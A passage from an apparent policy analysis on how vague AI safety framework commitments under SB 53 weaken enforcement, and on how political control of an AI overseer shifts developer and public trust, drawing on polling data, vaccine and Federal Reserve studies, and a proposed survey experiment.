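Companies covered by SB 53 write their own promises, which can differ in how clear they are. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that completes 40 of 100 simulated break-ins, and another promises "appropriate safeguards" for models with "significant" cyber capability. Both then release a model that completes 55. The Attorney General could easily prove that the first company broke its promise but would need experts to argue about whether the second did, so a lawyer would advise either company to use the second wording.

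SB 53 limits this temptation by requiring every framework to cover certain subjects, but a company can describe how it sets thresholds without committing to a number. A company can also put its more ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. This separation might let Anthropic set bolder goals without fear of a lawsuit, but it could also leave the state to enforce the less demanding document.

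The state could reduce the reward for vagueness by requiring each framework to name the test, the cut-off and the consequence of crossing it. Companies might then choose very high cut-offs, so somebody would also have to check that they were reasonable.

### Breach, amendment and vagueness

A company can fail to be held to a threshold in three ways, and only one of them is a breach.

| What happened | Example | What outsiders can establish |
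|---|---|---|
| The company broke its rule | Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late | The breach, if the company admits it or an insider reports it |
| The company changed its rule before breaking it | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | The date and wording of the change, but not whether the company would have kept the old rule |
| The rule was too vague to break | OpenAI requires "sufficient" safeguards for a Critical model | That the company added safeguards, but not whether they met the standard |

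Clear breaches seem to be rare and minor, but this is weak evidence that companies keep their thresholds. Anthropic removed its most demanding promise before a model forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word. OpenAI's rule for Critical models leaves so much to the company's judgment that even a bad decision might comply with the rule.

A larger fine would discourage breaches but would give companies more reason to amend their rules early or word them loosely. A waiting period would deal with early amendments. If Anthropic had needed to give 12 months' notice before loosening its policy, the pledge to pause would have applied until February 2027 and covered the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models released in June 2026. The company could still have tightened its rules immediately. But people would disagree about which changes counted as loosening, as they could over Anthropic's repeated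 attempts to define automated AI research.

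## How political control affects the trust of developers and the public

Developers and the public both have to judge an overseer that answers to politicians, but for different decisions. A developer decides whether to spend money on safeguards now, so it cares whether the government will still apply the threshold when its model is ready, and whether rivals will face it too. Members of the public decide whether to believe an official who says a model is safe enough to release.

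### What developers do and say

After OpenAI submitted Astra for the government's voluntary review, Sam Altman said that working closely with safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important, CBS News reported. But submitting a model is weak evidence of trust, because after the Fable suspension a company might have thought refusing was riskier.

OpenAI's requests for a better-funded CAISSI and for mandatory national rules are more informative, because a company that expected the centre to treat it badly would be unlikely to ask for it to be strengthened. But the requests don't show that OpenAI expects today's arrangements to last. It might want a national law because it doubts that voluntary arrangements will last, or because a law would also bind its competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, acting in a personal capacity, went further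 and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

On 17 November, after the midterms, the law firm WilmerHale told companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that made a promise to a friendly administration may have to defend it in a hearing run by the other party. WilmerHale also expects questions about companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project.

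A change in political control can therefore make a voluntary promise more likely to be enforced, which makes it less attractive to make. The firm sells this kind of advice, though, and the companies that signed the White House accord don't seem to have been put off, since they agreed to further commitments on 3 December.

### Will it last, and will it bind rivals?

A developer can be sure that a rule will survive the next election and still doubt that officials will apply it evenly. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a model would earn its developer 30 and safeguards cost 15. Building safeguards also delays the launch, so the developer loses another 10 in customers if a rival skips them and the overseer doesn't block the rival's model. The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the overseer would block the developer's model if it had no safeguards.

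| Developer's choice | Expected profit if the rival must comply | Expected profit if the rival gets away with it |
|---|---|---|
| Build safeguards | 15 | 5 |
| Skip safeguards | 9 | 9 |

The developer builds safeguards only if it thinks the rule has more than a 40% chance of binding its rival. A favoured rival that expects only a 20% chance of being blocked would also skip them, because skipping is worth 24 to it. Favouritism towards one company can therefore leave both without safeguards, even if nobody repeals the rule.

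Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks contain clauses that depend on rivals' behaviour, which suggests that developers care whether their competitors meet the same standard. A statute or a second jurisdiction would make it more likely that some rule survives, as in the earlier survival example, but neither would stop officials from being lenient with a developer they favour.

### What the public says it wants

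Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of US adults in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Another 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means reducing those rules. Maintaining the rules had the support of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

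Other pollsters found similar majorities with different questions. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported a Harris poll about how companies should work, and Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll that mentioned competition with China. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) weighed the public interest against innovation, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked about government reviews.

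| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 2025 | Americans | Build AI slowly and get it right, or quickly despite mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Fox News, 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public interest, or promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
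| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels | Required government review of the most capable models, or voluntary review | 65% to 22% |

The last question is the closest to a release threshold and has the smallest majority. The institute's figures also depend on wording. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards, when the alternative was no regulation.

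Americans seem less keen on government testing of AI systems than on testing by independent experts. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies (respondents could evidently choose more than one). In Verasight's survey of 1,690 adults on 18–19 June, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% wanted companies to disclose their safety-test results and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.

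Respondents could support safety in these surveys without being asked to give up anything specific, such as a month's access to a tool they use at work.

### Confidence changes sides with the presidency

The best evidence on how a change of president affects trust comes from Pew Research Center, which asked the same question under Biden in 2024 and under Trump in 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2024 answers with those of 5,119 adults surveyed on 17–23 February 2026. The table gives the share with "not too much" or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

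| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | All | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| | Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| US companies | All | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

The parties swapped places. Republicans were 16 points more doubtful about the government under Biden, and Democrats were 13 points more doubtful under Trump.

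The answers about companies help separate views of the government from views of AI in general. Republicans' doubts about companies fell almost as much as their doubts about the government, so they may just have become more favorable to AI. Democrats' doubts about the government rose 14 points more than their doubts about companies. This comparison suggests that the change of president greatly reduced trust in the government among its opponents but barely raised it among its supporters. The comparison is imperfect, because Democrats may also have come to distrust AI companies for being close to Trump.

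The change seems to have come quickly. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 3,605 adults on 24–30 March 2025, about two months after Trump took office. According to The Next Web (2026), 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 44% of adults overall had a lot of trust or some trust, and 47% had little or none. This question was worded differently from the one in the table, so the percentages aren't comparable.

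When political control changes, the two parties' supporters can swap levels of trust while the national average stays the same. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,005 registered voters on 23–26 January and found that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same share as in 2023. But 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident.

Partisanship explains only part of the public's doubt about government AI policy. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults on 13–15 May whether government policy "will, or will not, make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways". Overall, 67% expected that it would not. The share was 80% among Democrats, 76% among independents and 47% among Republicans. If trust depended only on whether people's own party was in power, independents would be closer to the midpoint between the two parties.

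Most Republicans also want more AI regulation than their own president has introduced. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

People can support an oversight body without trusting the people who run it. On 19–21 January 2025, around Trump's inauguration, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people whether Congress should authorise the US AI Safety Institute. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were in favour. By June 2026, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported authorising a federal AI testing office.

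Republicans may have become more favourable to the centre because Trump now controlled it, because the question no longer used the Biden administration's name for it, or because they were more worried about AI. But Democrats didn't turn against it, even though their confidence in the government had fallen sharply. A new government might therefore find it easier to rebuild trust in the centre than we would expect from the confidence figures.

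The Democrats won in November, but many adults trust neither party with AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, in which 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would do better, and Democrats led by 51% to 46%, but a choice between two parties hides much of the doubt about both.

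In *The Congress that could decide AI*, Wiblin writes that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Pew found 63% and 2%. Wiblin may have combined two answers from the same survey, since Pew also found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government. The error hardly affects his argument, because AP-NORC and YouGov (2026) found that 64% and 65%, respectively, think AI is advancing too quickly.

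### Vaccines, health agencies and the Federal Reserve

These polls show that trust shifted when political control changed, but they can't prove that the change in control caused the shift. Studies in other fields have come closer to isolating the effect of political interference.

In July 2020, Kreps, Prasad and colleagues asked 1,971 US adults to choose between imaginary Covid-19 vaccines whose features varied at random. Their *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (2020) found that people were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a vaccine if it was endorsed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rather than by President Trump. Raising a vaccine's effectiveness from 50% to 70% had a similar effect, adding 7 points.

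Bokemper, Huber and colleagues (2021) varied the date of vaccine approval in *Timing of COVID-19 vaccine approval and endorsement by public figures*. People thought a vaccine was less safe and effective, and were less willing to take it, if it was approved a week before the 2020 election rather than a week after. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, raised confidence among supporters of both parties.

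People might doubt an AI model that officials cleared just before an election, even if the test was sound, as they might doubt a vaccine approved at such a time. They can refuse a vaccine, but they can't opt out of a cyberattack that uses a newly released model. People who distrust an AI overseer might therefore demand stricter rules or a ban.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary in February 2025 and dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June. In August the White House removed the CDC's director less than a month after she took office. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of adults who trusted the CDC for reliable vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to 47% in January 2026. Among Democrats it fell from nearly 90% to 55%.

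Overall trust in the CDC fell because Republicans didn't gain as much trust as Democrats lost. Pew's figures on AI show the same pattern, which suggests that a government can't count on its own supporters to replace the trust it loses. However, the CDC's advice on vaccines changed along with its leaders, so some people may have objected to the advice rather than to who controlled the agency. The CDC is also much better known than CAISI, which most Americans have probably never heard of, so removing CAISI's director should have less effect on public trust.

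*Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kung and Kind, 2019) studies tweets in which Trump pressed the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. It compares the prices of contracts whose value depends on future rates just before and just after each tweet. The rates traders expected fell on average, and the combined effect of the tweets was about a tenth of a percentage point. Trump hadn't changed any law or dismissed anyone, but traders apparently thought the Fed might give way.

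Traders are the closest parallel to developers, because they also lose money if they misjudge an overseer. In the first example of safeguards, a president's remark that lowered a developer's estimate of the chance of enforcement from 55% to 45% would be enough to stop the work. But the size of the effect on traders doesn't carry over to AI. The Fed sets one public interest rate about every six weeks, so traders can constantly check their guesses, while an AI overseer makes a few decisions a year and may keep its reasons secret. No widely traded contract depends on a release threshold, so nobody can measure developers' expectations minute by minute.

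### Three explanations of lost trust

People might lose trust in an overseer because of who controls it, because it stops publishing its findings, or because its decisions look biased. All three causes were present, or seemed to be, in Washington in 2026, so their effects on trust are hard to separate. The table shows what changed in each piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Political control | Publication | Apparent even-handedness |
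|---|---|---|---|
| Pew on AI, 2024 to 2026 | New president | Before the 2026 halt | Before the Fable suspension |
| Annenberg, spring to summer 2026 | Same president | Model assessments halted | Fable suspended |
| Vaccine experiments | Suspicion of interference varied at random | Not tested | Not tested |
| KFF on the CDC, 2023 to 2026 | New president and agency leaders | Some disruption | Not tested |
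| Fed tweets | Pressure rose | No change | Not relevant, since the Fed sets one rate for everyone |

Political control is the best-supported explanation for these changes in confidence. Officials halted CAISI's model assessments in June 2026, four months after Pew's survey, so the halt can't explain why Democrats had already lost confidence. It also can't explain why Republicans gained confidence, since both parties could read the same reports. The vaccine experiments and the Fed study also found that suspected interference affects trust by itself.

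A change in political control can't explain all of the public's distrust, because 62% of Americans already doubted the government under Biden. The polls also can't separate the effect of which party holds power from the effect of its policies. Democrats may distrust Trump's government because he prefers light regulation, and might trust a Republican president who wanted strict thresholds.

There is much less evidence on publication. Annenberg asked people before and after the events of June whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and the share who thought so rose from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be chance. The question also wasn't about trust, and many respondents may not have heard of the halt or the suspension. Verasight found that 89% supported disclosing test results, which shows that people want openness but not that it would make them trust the overseer.

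Publishing test results might still make up for political control. ABC News compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. The agency that does this also answers to the president. Nobody has tested whether an AI overseer could earn trust in the same way.

Evidence is scarcest on whether developers and the public trust the government to treat AI companies equally. None of these polls asked about it, and the public may not notice unequal treatment. Developers would notice, but they rarely accuse a regulator of favouritism in public while it is reviewing their models. Anthropic's call for a transparent process based on technical facts is about the closest any developer has come to doing so.

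### An experiment that would separate them

A survey experiment could vary the three explanations independently. Each respondent would read about a laboratory that tests AI models against a published threshold. The description would combine one version of each of these facts at random:

- The laboratory's director answers to the president, or to a board that the president can't dismiss.
- The laboratory publishes every test result, or keeps them all secret.
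- It recently delayed two equally capable models, one from a company that donated to the president and one from a company that criticised him, or it delayed only the critic's.

The president would be a Democrat in half of the descriptions and a Republican in the rest, which makes 16 versions. Each version would have to state all three facts, because people who read only that the director answers to the president might assume that the results were secret and the decisions biased. The threshold would be the same in every version, so that respondents weren't reacting to stricter or looser policy.

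Respondents would then estimate how likely the laboratory would be to stop the next model that failed, and say whether they would believe an announcement that a model had passed. If political control matters, having the laboratory answer to the president should reduce trust mainly among his opponents. If publication matters, it should raise trust whichever party is in power. If bias matters, delaying only the critic's model should reduce trust even among the president's supporters.

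With 8,000 respondents, 4,000 would read each version of each fact, enough to reliably detect a difference of about three percentage points or more. To test whether publication makes up for political control, the researchers would have to compare groups of 2,000 and could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more.

The same design would work less well for developers. Only a few hundred people decide how much the leading companies spend on safeguards, and they might exaggerate their doubts to try to get a better rule. Researchers would learn more by comparing what companies spent on safeguards before and after an election or the dismissal of an overseer, but companies don't publish those figures in enough detail.
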